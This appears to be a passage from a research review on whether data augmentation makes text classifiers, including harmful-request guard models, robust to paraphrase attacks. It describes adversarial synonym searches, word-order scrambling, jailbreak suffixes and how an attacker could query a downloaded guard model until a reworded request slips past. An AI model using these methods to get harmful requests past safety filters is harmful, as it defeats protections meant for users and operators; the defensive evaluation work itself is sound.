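Longpre and colleagues tested EDA and English–German back-translation on three pretrained models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, with six datasets. For each case, they tried 30 combinations of settings, trained the best one 20 times, and kept the ten runs that did best on validation data. The table shows the average change in accuracy from augmentation, in percentage points.

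| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

Even these small gains overstate the benefit of augmentation, because they come from the better of the two methods and the augmented models had twice as many tuning attempts in total. BERT's gains also depend heavily on one dataset, MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Without MNLI, they fall well below one point. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons.

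Longpre and colleagues think that pretraining already supplies what the edits add. A small network whose original training data lacks the word "latch" cannot connect it with "lock" unless an augmented copy swaps one for the other. A pretrained model has already processed both words in thousands of similar sentences, so it represents them similarly from the start. It has also processed many ways of phrasing the same question, a kind of variation that back-translation through German adds along with new word choices.

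They found some support for this in film reviews that a small network could classify only with augmentation but RoBERTa could classify without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with 116 in a hundred random reviews. XLNet and RoBERTa also had more pretraining than BERT and gained less from augmentation. But three models are too few to settle this, and they differ in more than the amount of pretraining. Familiarity with single words cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and Zou's small networks still benefited from EDA even though they also started with word representations learned from a large body of text.

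If the explanation is right, augmentation should help a pretrained model only when it adds wording that matters for the task and was rare in pretraining. A euphemism that a few people use for a drug might qualify, unlike a dictionary synonym for "lock", but neither WordNet nor a translator is likely to supply the euphemism.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies found larger gains, mostly when the classifier had very little training data. *Transplant Then Regenerate* used ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, with only ten labelled examples per class. Without augmentation, its accuracy on film reviews was 52.3%, barely above chance. EDA raised this to 56.8%, back-translation to 60.1%, and extra real reviews to 65.4%. When the task was to classify questions by type, back-translation raised accuracy from 50.8% to 56.5%, and extra real questions raised it to 74.3%. These results don't necessarily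 conflict with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose smallest training sets had 500 examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, trained BERT on 1,200 examples from each of 12 datasets. EDA raised accuracy by an average of 6.7% and back-translation by 6.3%, relative to the original accuracy, but the gains varied widely across datasets.

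| Dataset | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 74.1% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| MNLI | 42.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.0% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 74.6% | 73.1% | 70.4% |

The Symptoms and MNLI datasets account for more than 60% of EDA's average gain. On SST-2 and SUBJ, the methods had little effect on accuracy, as Longpre and colleagues also found in 2020. Both EDA and back-translation lowered accuracy on CoLA, which makes sense because its labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical. A random swap can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, and back-translation can correct an ungrammatical one. Either change makes the original label wrong.

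The large gain on Symptoms may come more from extra training than from varied wording. Without augmentation, accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across repeated runs, and EDA cut this to 1.5. Extra copies give a model more training steps in each pass through the data, and that alone can make its results more consistent.

Radliński and colleagues controlled for this by duplicating examples without changing a word. Their task was to recognise emotions in Reddit comments, and they augmented the examples of the five rarest emotions, including grief and pride. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score on those emotions rose from 0.17 to 0.31 with plain duplicates and to 0.39 with DeepL back-translations. For another model, LaBSE, it rose from 0.21 to 0.33 and 0.38. Duplication alone therefore gave between 60% and 75% of the gain from back-translation.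 The rest may not all come from new wording, because the ten pivot languages allowed for more copies than duplication did.

The newest comparison, by Mayaleh and Mayaleh, reports the largest gains, but they are almost certainly an error. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, went from 83.0% to 98.3% when they added the back-translations that barely differed from the originals. They write that they kept augmented copies out of the test data. But if they pooled the 5,000 reviews with their 5,000 copies and used each tenth in turn as the test set, about 90% of the test reviews would have a near-identical counterpart in the training data. A classifier that got all of those right by memorization, and 83% of the rest, would score 98.3%, exactly the reported figure.

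*Guiding Generative Language Models for Data Augmentation in Few-Shot Text Classification* (Edwards, Ushio and colleagues, 2021) includes a small test on toxic comments, which are closer to harmful requests. fastText, a simple word-based classifier, got an F1 score of 0.442 when trained on ten comments per class. Adding ten altered copies per class lowered the score to 0.433 with synonym replacement and 0.436 with back-translation. Adding ten more real comments per class instead raised it only to 0.448, so this test could hardly have shown a benefit from any method.

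All these models are also small by current standards. The largest that Wang and colleagues tested has 738 million parameters, and EDA changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.8 points on three datasets. Llama Guard 3 8B has more than ten times as many parameters.

### Accuracy and evasion

Nobody in these experiments tried to get a text past the classifier. The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, and their writers had no reason to avoid particular words. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests included 20 that someone had reworded to get past the classifier. The classifier could improve from 770 correct verdicts to 800, the same gain of three percentage points that EDA produced with 500 training examples, and still miss all 20.

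Augmentation could help against evasion even when it does not improve accuracy. A pretrained classifier that already handles ordinary requests well has little accuracy left to gain, but augmentation could still make its classifications more consistent when people reword their requests. The disappointing results of Longpre and colleagues do not rule this out.

The duplication experiment is the clearest reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of resistance to paraphrase. Adding identical copies produced most of the accuracy improvement that back-translation did, even though copies contain no rewording and so cannot teach a classifier that two differently worded requests mean the same thing.

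## Random rewording compared with an attacker's search

Augmentation trains a classifier on rewordings that a program picks at random, while an attacker picks the one that works best. The difference is between an average and a maximum. Let $B(x)$ be the set of allowed rewordings of a text $x$ with correct label $y$. Let $\ell(x', y)$ be the classifier's loss on a rewording $x'$, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Augmentation lowers the average loss over rewordings that the program samples from some distribution $q$:

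$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\;\ell(x', y)$$

An attacker looks for the rewording with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(x', y)$$

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) calls the highest loss over a text's allowed rewordings the robust loss. It counts a classifier as robust on a text only if the classifier gets every allowed rewording right. A classifier that errs on one rewording in 10,000 has an average error rate of 0.01% on that text, but it isn't robust.

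### An example with 9.8 million rewordings

Suppose a program can replace ten words in a harmful request, and each has four synonyms. Counting the original word, there are five choices at each position, so the request has $5^{10}$ versions, or about 9.8 million. If one version in 10,000 gets past the classifier, about 977 versions do.

A developer makes 16 random copies of the request for training, the number Wei and Zou suggest for small datasets. The probability that at least one of them is an evading version is

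$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16} \approx 0.16\%$$

An attacker who tries 10,000 random versions finds an evading one with probability $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%.

An attacker who can see the classifier's score needs far fewer tries. The simplest method is to go through the request word by word, try the four synonyms at each position, and keep whichever word gives the lowest score. This takes 40 tries. If the classifier adds up a weight for each word, like the crude one in the lock example, those 40 tries find the lowest score among all 9.8 million versions, because the best choice at one position doesn't depend on the others. In a neural network the words interact, so this method may miss the best version, but it still works well. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran such a search against BERT on news articles averaging 44 words. The search averaged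 317 tries per article and changed the verdict for about 80% of the articles that BERT had classified correctly.

Augmentation may still help despite this arithmetic, because a classifier can learn from 16 copies how to treat versions it never trained on. Suppose the training cuts the share of evading versions to one in 100,000. The attacker with 10,000 random tries then has only about a 10% chance of success. But about 98 evading versions remain, and a guided search may still find one. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much augmentation helps against a search.

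### Searching for synonyms in film reviews

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and influential search based on natural selection. The search starts with 60 copies of a text, each with a different word replacement. In each round, the program scores every copy with the classifier, combines pairs of copies, favoring the more successful ones, and then replaces another word in each result. It runs for up to 20 rounds. The replacements come from a collection of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) in which synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. A language model filters out candidates that don't fit the surrounding text.

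The target was a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. On 1,000 correctly classified reviews, the search changed the classification 97% of the time and replaced about 15% of the words. A simpler search that edited a single copy of the review one word at a time succeeded 52% of the time. In one review that changed from negative to positive, the attacker's search replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" with "youngsters".

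As a defence, Alzantot and colleagues also ran the search on training reviews, added 1,000 of the resulting texts to the 25,000 originals, and retrained the network from scratch. It classified nearly all of the 1,000 additions correctly, but the search worked just as well on new reviews. The network seems to have memorised the additions without learning to ignore this kind of rewording. The experiment was preliminary and added few texts, so a larger number might still have helped.

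Jia and colleagues used many more copies, four for each training example. In each copy, any word could be randomly changed to one of up to eight similar words. They attacked the resulting networks with a version of the same genetic search. They also tried certified training, which trains against a bound on the worst case. The table gives the accuracy under attack of one of their networks for each task. The entailment task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

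| Training | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 40.5% |
| With four random copies per example | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Training on randomly reworded copies helped on both tasks. On film reviews, the network was still wrong about two times in three under attack, and using between 1 and 64 copies per review did not bring it close to the certified network. On entailment, the copies gave most of the benefit of certified training.

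Length probably explains much of this difference. The median film review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions. In the entailment task, the search could change only one of the two sentences, and that sentence averages nine words. Requests such as the lock question are about that short, so the entailment results may better indicate how well augmentation would work against synonym swaps in harmful requests. But an attacker can write a longer request, which gives a search more words to change.

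Training on randomly reworded copies helped least against combinations of many changes. The search could still fool the network trained this way by changing many words at once, but when it fooled the certified network, it nearly always changed only a couple of words.

That network was also usually confident in the correct verdicts that the search turned into wrong ones. It had been at least 70% confident about the original review in 87% of these cases, compared with 14% for the certified network. Sending uncertain requests to human review, as some filters do, would therefore not identify the requests that an attacker can easily reword.

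### How certified training works

Certified training avoids searching through the versions one by one. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues take the vectors of all allowed words and record the lowest and highest value of each number in them. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range in which the network's internal values must lie, whatever combination of words the attacker chooses. The name for this is interval bound propagation. It ends with an upper bound $u$ on the loss that any allowed version can cause, and training minimises

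$$(1 - \kappa)\,\ell + \kappa\,u$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the original text and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the worst case gets.

The crude lock classifier, with its starting score of 0.05, is a small example. Suppose the allowed replacements give "pick" a weight between 0.10 and 0.35 and "lock" a weight between 0.20 and 0.30, while "neighbour's" has no replacements and adds 0.10. Every version of the request scores between 0.45 and 0.80. The lower end is below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier isn't guaranteed to flag every version. Certified training would change the weights until the lower end rose above 0.5.

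For film reviews, Jia and colleagues could guarantee correct classification of every allowed version of 74.2% of the test reviews. Almost as many survived the genetic search, so a better search could have caused errors on few more reviews. Obtaining this guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

A simpler way to get a guarantee would be to treat all similar words as the same word. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

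The guarantee covers only the word list, so it would not extend to the question about the couple next door and their deadbolt. It is also hard to obtain for large models, since the ranges widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the ranges become too loose to use. Its own, different method certified 76% of film reviews and 91% of Yelp reviews. Interval bounds would presumably be even harder to apply to guard models, which are much larger.

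### Changes to sentence structure

Synonym swaps don't change a sentence's structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a paraphraser that rewrites a sentence to fit a target structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause. They trained it on millions of back-translated sentence pairs. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier classified the original correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly.

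For each test sentence, the researchers generated up to ten paraphrases with different structures. They called the sentence "broken" if the classifier got the original right but at least one paraphrase wrong. This amounts to a small search, since one success in about ten tries is enough. They then added paraphrases of the same kinds to the training data and repeated the test. They did the same with ordinary back-translations through Czech.

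| Task | Kind of paraphrase | Broken before | Broken after | Paraphrases that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Controlled structure | 41.8% | 31.4% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 68.1% |
| Entailment | Controlled structure | 33.8% | 19.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 81.0% |

The last column is based on crowd workers' labels for a sample of the paraphrases that fooled the classifier. Accuracy on the original test sentences changed by less than one point in every case.

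Training on back-translations made a sentiment classifier almost no more robust, even to other back-translations. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of structural variety, since 29% of the back-translations they checked had the same basic structure as the original. Paraphrases with controlled sentence structures did better, but training and testing used the same set of structures. The experiment therefore shows robustness only to those structures, as Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker can use others.

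In *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2021) used back-translations without labels. They made 20 back-translations of each training text, trained BERT and RoBERTa to fill in missing words in them, and then trained the models on the labelled originals. Because the back-translations had no labels, one that changed the meaning could not introduce a false label. On test texts with random synonym swaps, character edits and new back-translations, these models generally gained more accuracy than models that had learned to fill in words using only the originals.

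The gains on back-translated tests are the least surprising, because the same translation system produced the training texts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method should help in practice, including where people distort the language on purpose. Their tests don't support the claim about deliberate distortion, because they altered every text at random. That measures stability under noise and provides little evidence of resistance to an attacker who searches for wording that evades the classifier.

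### What happens when the attacker uses other synonyms

In many tests of defences, the defender and the attacker use the same list of synonyms. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues gave the two sides different lists and tested eleven defences for BERT under the same limits. They used several search programs, including TextFooler, which looks for replacements among a word's neighbours in a collection of word vectors, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context. The table gives the model's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics.

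| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| With copies made by the attack itself | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |

Developers make the copies in the second row by running the attack on the training set, not by rewording at random, so they have to know in advance which attack to expect. Even with these copies added to the training data, TextFooler brought accuracy below 40%. On film reviews, which are longer, the copies raised accuracy under BERT-Attack only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

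FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues developed, needs no list of synonyms. It shifts the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss most and trains the model on the shifted vectors. This approximates the maximum loss instead of the average. On film reviews, it kept accuracy at about 40% or higher under every attack they tried. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real words, so people cannot read them to check whether the label still holds.

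Li and colleagues then let three of the defences use the attacker's word list. Their accuracy against TextFooler rose by 11 to 16 points, even though their original lists already overlapped heavily with the attacker's. Published results from tests with a shared list therefore overstate how well a defence would do against someone who picks their own words.

In *SCAT*, Wu and Yeung (2023) trained BERT without labels to represent two altered copies of a text similarly, then trained a simple classifier on those representations. One version replaced some words in the copies with random words, and the other replaced them with synonyms gathered the same way as in TextFooler. Wu and Yeung attacked both versions with TextFooler and BERT-Attack. BERT can propose "bad" as a replacement for "good" because both fit the context, so they also ran BERT-Attack with antonyms filtered out.

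| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, antonyms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 95.3% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Synonyms | 89.4% | 63.4% | 18.6% | 30.2% |

Training on synonyms gave by far the best result against the attack that uses those synonyms. Against BERT-Attack it did no better than ordinary BERT, and with antonyms removed it did worse. Wu and Yeung think the model overfits the synonym set. They call the experiment preliminary, and the table shows only one run of each of the two trained versions. Still, when they ran the random-word training twice more, its results changed by about five points at most, much less than the gaps in the table.

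If this pattern holds for harmful requests, a developer who both trains and tests on WordNet synonyms could be badly misled.

### Do the successful rewordings still mean the same?

All these figures assume that the attacks do not change the correct label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that the attacks mostly do not preserve meaning, and that BERT looks fragile because the text they produce is bad.

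Hauser and colleagues examined four attacks on BERT models that sorted news by topic or Yelp reviews by sentiment. Three of the attacks changed between 65% and 93% of the models' correct classifications. The researchers took 100 word replacements from each attack, showed them to crowd workers in a short stretch of text, and asked the workers to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements got an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree"). For the BAE attack, the share was 3%.

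An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is. If a share $p$ of replacements preserves the meaning, and an attack replaces $i$ words with probability $P(i)$, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i P(i)\, p^i$$

If each replacement independently has a 24% chance of being valid ($p = 0.24$), a text with three replacements has a 1.4% chance. By this estimate, about 4% of successful TextFooler attacks and 1% of successful BAE attacks are valid.

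Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a detector to recognise texts altered by an attack, then restricted the attacks' search to rewordings that the detector classified as normal. On short movie reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 84.7% to 13.9%.

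Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler checks each new version against the previous one rather than the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. With the check corrected, its success rate without any defence fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Requiring the words and sentences to be more similar lowered the rates further, to 8% and 11%.

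The case that these attacks exaggerate the problem is strong, but the figure of 96% to 99% is probably too high for judging classifiers. Nobody rated the complete texts, and the estimate treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than the estimate implies. Suppose half the texts allow good replacements 48% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 24%, but 5.5% of attacks with three replacements would be valid, not 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues expect their figure to be too low instead, partly because people are less willing to accept a sentence with several changes.

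Asking whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning is also a stricter test than asking whether it keeps the label. "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's gate?" doesn't mean the same as the question about the door, and raters might well reject the change. But the request is still harmful, and a classifier that lets it through is wrong. Alzantot and colleagues ran their own attack on reviews, then asked 20 volunteers for the sentiment of the complete altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. In the experiments by Iyyer and colleagues, between 68% and 81% of paraphrases kept the label. The attacks differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the results clearly depend heavily on what raters are asked.

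### A better result for augmentation

Hauser and colleagues then showed that augmentation can block many of these attacks. While BERT trains, their program finds the words that matter most to the prediction, up to 40% of the text, and replaces each with a random word from the same neighbourhood that TextFooler searches. It picks less similar neighbours more often, because the attacks do too. BERT then trains on both the altered and original texts.

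TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Training took about 5.5 hours on the news data, compared with 160 hours for a method that ran an attack throughout training. That method lowered TextFooler's success rate on news further, to 35%.

Augmentation probably works here because it supplies words that are rare in the training data. In the news articles that BERT was trained on, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times, while their substitutes appeared a median of 18 times. A classifier has little chance to learn what such rare words imply, and augmentation gives it more examples of them. The random copies in earlier experiments could also supply rare words, but their substitutions were not concentrated on the words that determine the classifier's verdict.

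This result deserves less weight because the defence used TextFooler's own neighbourhoods, and Hauser and colleagues always set the defence to match the limits of the attack. When BERT-Attack was restricted to the same neighbourhoods, augmentation reduced its success rate from 50% to 16% on Yelp reviews, but only from 21% to 19% on news.

Hauser and colleagues got every rate below 5% by adding a second step, in which BERT classifies eight random rewordings of each incoming text and the system adds up the scores. But the attacks had searched for weaknesses in BERT without this step. An attacker who could query the complete system might do better, as they acknowledge.

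Their criticism of the attacks also applies to their own defence. If most replacements change the meaning, training on them with the old label can teach a classifier to keep that label when it is no longer correct, which the attack test measures as robustness. Other defences that researchers tested with these attacks have the same problem. It probably affects the comparison by Jia and colleagues less, because they allowed at most eight neighbours per word, while TextFooler considers 50.

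Results under strict similarity limits are the most informative, because more of the rewordings should be valid. Under these limits, augmentation cut TextFooler's success rate from 7.5% to 4.5% on news and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp reviews. This suggests that augmentation can help against a search for close synonyms when the developer knows roughly which substitutions the attacker will try, but it is not evidence about other rewordings.

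### From reviews and news to harmful requests

These experiments used sentiment, topic and entailment models, most of them small by current standards. The distinction between the average and the maximum applies to any classifier, but the percentages do not apply to harmful-request classifiers.

Harmful requests have a different test of validity, because a person who rewords a request for help with a break-in wants a useful answer. If the new wording no longer asks for that help, the chat model's answer will be useless even if the request passes the filter. This test rules out many of the invalid successes that Hauser and colleagues complain about. But the person doesn't need natural prose, only a request the chat model understands, even if it is clumsy and full of odd synonyms. The requirement that Wang and colleagues impose would therefore exclude attacks that work in practice. A sound experiment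 would send each rewording that gets past the filter to a chat model and check whether the answer gives the help the original asked for.

The attacker also has more freedom than TextFooler, because they don't have to stay within a list of neighbouring words or keep 70% of the text unchanged. The results with mismatched synonym lists are therefore more relevant than those with shared lists, but even they probably overstate how well the defences work.

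Limited feedback helps the defender, at least for some systems. The searches described here depend on knowing how each change affects the score. A chatbot's user usually sees only whether an answer arrives, and a company can notice an account that sends 300 versions of one request. One of the defences in the benchmark by Li and colleagues classifies many random variations of a text and combines the results. Under TextFooler, BERT with this defence kept 31.8% accuracy on news when the search had access to the average score, and 78.6% when it had access only to the variations' votes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the search losing its guidance, and warn against taking it as proof of a more robust model.

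This protection is weak for guard models that anyone can download. An attacker can run Llama Guard on their own computer, check the probability of the word "unsafe" after each change, and keep rewording the request for as long as they like. The company that uses the model then receives only the version that already gets past it.

False positives matter more in a harmful-request classifier than in a topic classifier, where mistaking sport for business does limited damage. The experiments mostly report accuracy over all classes. Certified training lowered accuracy on film reviews by eight points, and a filter would be unusable if that loss fell on harmless requests, given that Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse one harmless conversation in a thousand. A fair test of augmentation would match the false-positive rates of the original and augmented classifiers, give the attacker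 the same number of tries against each, and let the attacker use words that the augmentation program never used.

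## Training on sentences with broken grammar or spelling

Synonym replacement and back-translation are meant to produce sentences that someone might write. The other three edits in EDA, random swap, deletion and insertion, often break the grammar. A random swap can produce "How can I door the lock on my neighbour's pick?" Character noise damages the spelling instead, as in "How can I p1ck the lokc". Li and colleagues, in their survey of augmentation methods, give the usual defence of random swaps, which is that people can still read a sentence after a slight change of order. That justifies keeping the original label, but it doesn't explain why training on such sentences should make the classifier harder to evade.

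### Why damaged text might help

One explanation is that noise acts as regularisation, making it harder for a classifier to depend on any single word. The crude lock classifier from the first section gives the original request a score of 0.80. If an edit deletes "pick", the score falls to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, but the copy is still labelled "harmful". Training therefore raises the weights of the remaining words. Suppose "neighbour's" and "door" both end up at 0.25. The classifier then gives "How do I open my neighbour's door without the key?" a score of 0.55 and correctly flags it.

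This works only for paraphrases that keep some of the original words. The question about the couple next door and their deadbolt scores 0.30 and still passes. "Who should repair my neighbour's door?" also scores 0.55, so the classifier now flags a harmless question that it used to let through.

The other explanation is that a classifier trained on misspelled words can learn what their tokens stand for. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which language models split text. A common word like "lock" is usually a single token, while "l0ck" may break into several that rarely occur together. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) trains a filter for fraudulent emails on such misspellings, corrupting about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training texts. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish-language test for guard models, includes a copy of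 its examples with typos and swapped characters, on the grounds that a guard should flag "bom6" as readily as "bomb".

Training on sentences with broken spelling or grammar should help a classifier handle the same kinds of errors. But a fluent paraphrase has no such errors to handle.

### When random edits improve accuracy

Wei and Zou found that swaps helped less at rates of 30% or more, which nearly shuffle the whole sentence. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (Wang, 2022) attributes EDA's success to keywords. A few words usually carry the sentiment of a review, and swaps and insertions keep all of them, while deletion and synonym replacement can remove some. If that is right, the edits work because the keywords survive, but someone evading a harmful-request classifier will try to avoid the keywords.

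Wang then chose the task of deciding whether two questions are equivalent, which depends more on exact meaning. This is close to what a classifier must do to resist paraphrase. Wang applied EDA's four edits and a mixture of them to Chinese and English question pairs, then trained three kinds of small network without pretraining. The table gives the networks' average accuracy.

| Original training pairs | Chinese, no edits | Chinese, with edits | English, no edits | English, with edits |
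|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| 50,000 | 66.3% | 67.6% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| 100,000 | 68.8% | 71.3% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| Full set (about 240,000 to 260,000) | 73.8% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 77.9% |

The edits lowered accuracy on small training sets and raised it on large ones, whereas Wei and Zou found the largest gains on small sets. Wang suspects that false matches caused the drop. Swapping two words can turn a question about trains from London to Paris into one about trains from Paris to London, but the pair keeps the label "same question". With enough real examples, the networks seem to learn despite these errors.

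Even the gains on large sets may come from the extra training steps that come with more copies. Wang did not check this by training on plain duplicates, the control that Radliński and colleagues used.

### Classifiers that ignore word order

Many classifiers can handle scrambled sentences without any special training. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) took examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly and shuffled all the words in one sentence of each. On five of six two-way tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%. For film reviews, 84% of predictions stayed correct, and Pham and colleagues estimate that the most important word alone is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews.

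Swapping two nouns also tended to leave the models' predictions unchanged, though it can change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical. A model that checks whether a passage answers a question gave the same output for "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" and "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled sentences so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 79% of examples in a three-way entailment task, though crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were no more sensitive to the shuffling than smaller ones.

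The best-known figure comes from *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), which rearranged the words of each entailment example in 100 ways. For 98.7% of the examples, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one rearrangement. A model that guessed among the three labels would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries, so the average across rearrangements is more useful. For examples RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, it also gave the correct label to an average of 71% of the rearrangements.

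The remaining 29% also matter because some rearrangements change a correct verdict, so an attacker could search word orders as well as synonyms. The search would be useful if the chat model behind the filter could still interpret the scrambled request.

A harmful-request classifier is sometimes right to ignore word order. If a chat model can understand a scrambled request for help with a burglary, the classifier should flag it. But ignoring word order causes errors when only the order separates a harmless request from a harmful one. For example, "How can antivirus detect malware?" is a question about defence, while "How can malware detect antivirus?" is more useful to someone trying to hide malware. The word-order studies used reviews, entailment and similar tasks, so it is an open question how often guard models confuse such pairs.

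### Does training on swaps deepen the habit?

Training on random word swaps is likely to make a classifier less sensitive to word order. A random swap in the five-word antivirus question has a one-in-ten chance of exchanging "antivirus" and "malware", and the altered copy keeps the label "harmless". Even a swap that only breaks the grammar trains the classifier to give the same answer when the word order changes.

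None of the three word-order studies directly tested whether training on copies with swapped words makes a classifier ignore word order. A direct test would compare a classifier trained on swapped copies with one trained without them, and count how often each keeps its prediction when reordering the words changes the correct label. Gupta and colleagues came closest by training models only on shuffled sentences. On normal film reviews, the resulting model was 92.0% accurate, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training, so a classifier evidently needs little information about word order to do well on this task. But they did not report whether the model trained on shuffled text ignored word order more than the ordinary one did.

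Training a model to detect changes in word order makes it less likely to give the same verdict when words are shuffled. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then trained it on the target task. The share of correct verdicts that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 84% to 77% on film reviews and from 81% to 64% on an entailment task. Accuracy on normal sentences fell by 0.3 points on the reviews and rose slightly on the other tasks. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) nevertheless calls the method unreliable, because accuracy on shuffled text stays well above chance.

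Gupta and colleagues had more success by adding a separate label, "invalid", for damaged text. Their models recognised at least 95% of it and lost no more than two points of accuracy on normal text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about rearranged sentences, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. For a harmful-request classifier, though, an "invalid" label would leave open whether the request is harmful, since clumsy word order may come from an attacker or from someone still learning English.

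The models seem to have information about word order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reports that a simple linear model could recover words' positions from the internal representations of language models, even ones pretrained on shuffled text. Whether a classifier ignores word order therefore probably depends on what its training rewards, which makes the label on a swapped copy important. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes a more careful swap for entailment, which exchanges the subject and object and changes the label. The new label is still sometimes wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

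Training on word swaps that always keep the original label probably makes these models more likely to ignore word order, but perhaps not by much, because they already ignored most changes to it.

### Random suffixes and an unseen attack

Noise has a clearer benefit when the attack looks like noise. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, built Adversarial Prompt Shield, a small classifier based on DistilBERT. They made copies of their training texts with a random suffix of twenty strings, such as word fragments and symbols, and kept the original labels. They added suffixes to both safe and unsafe texts so that a suffix alone did not reveal the label.

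One test used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The F1 scores imply that, without suffix training, the classifier caught about 86% of the original requests but only 27% of those with a random suffix. With suffix training, it caught all of them in both forms. Its average F1 over all the test collections rose from 60.4% to 73.4% on text with suffixes and hardly changed on unaltered text (73.9% before, 73.5% after). Most of the collections include safe texts, so it was not simply flagging everything.

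Kim and colleagues then tested suffixes from a published attack that was not used in training. The attack searches for a near-gibberish string that, when added after a request, gets a chat model to comply. Without a classifier, it obtained harmful answers from three chat models for 25% to 45% of requests. An older safety classifier reduced this only to 23% to 41%, while the classifier trained on random suffixes reduced it to 1% to 2%.

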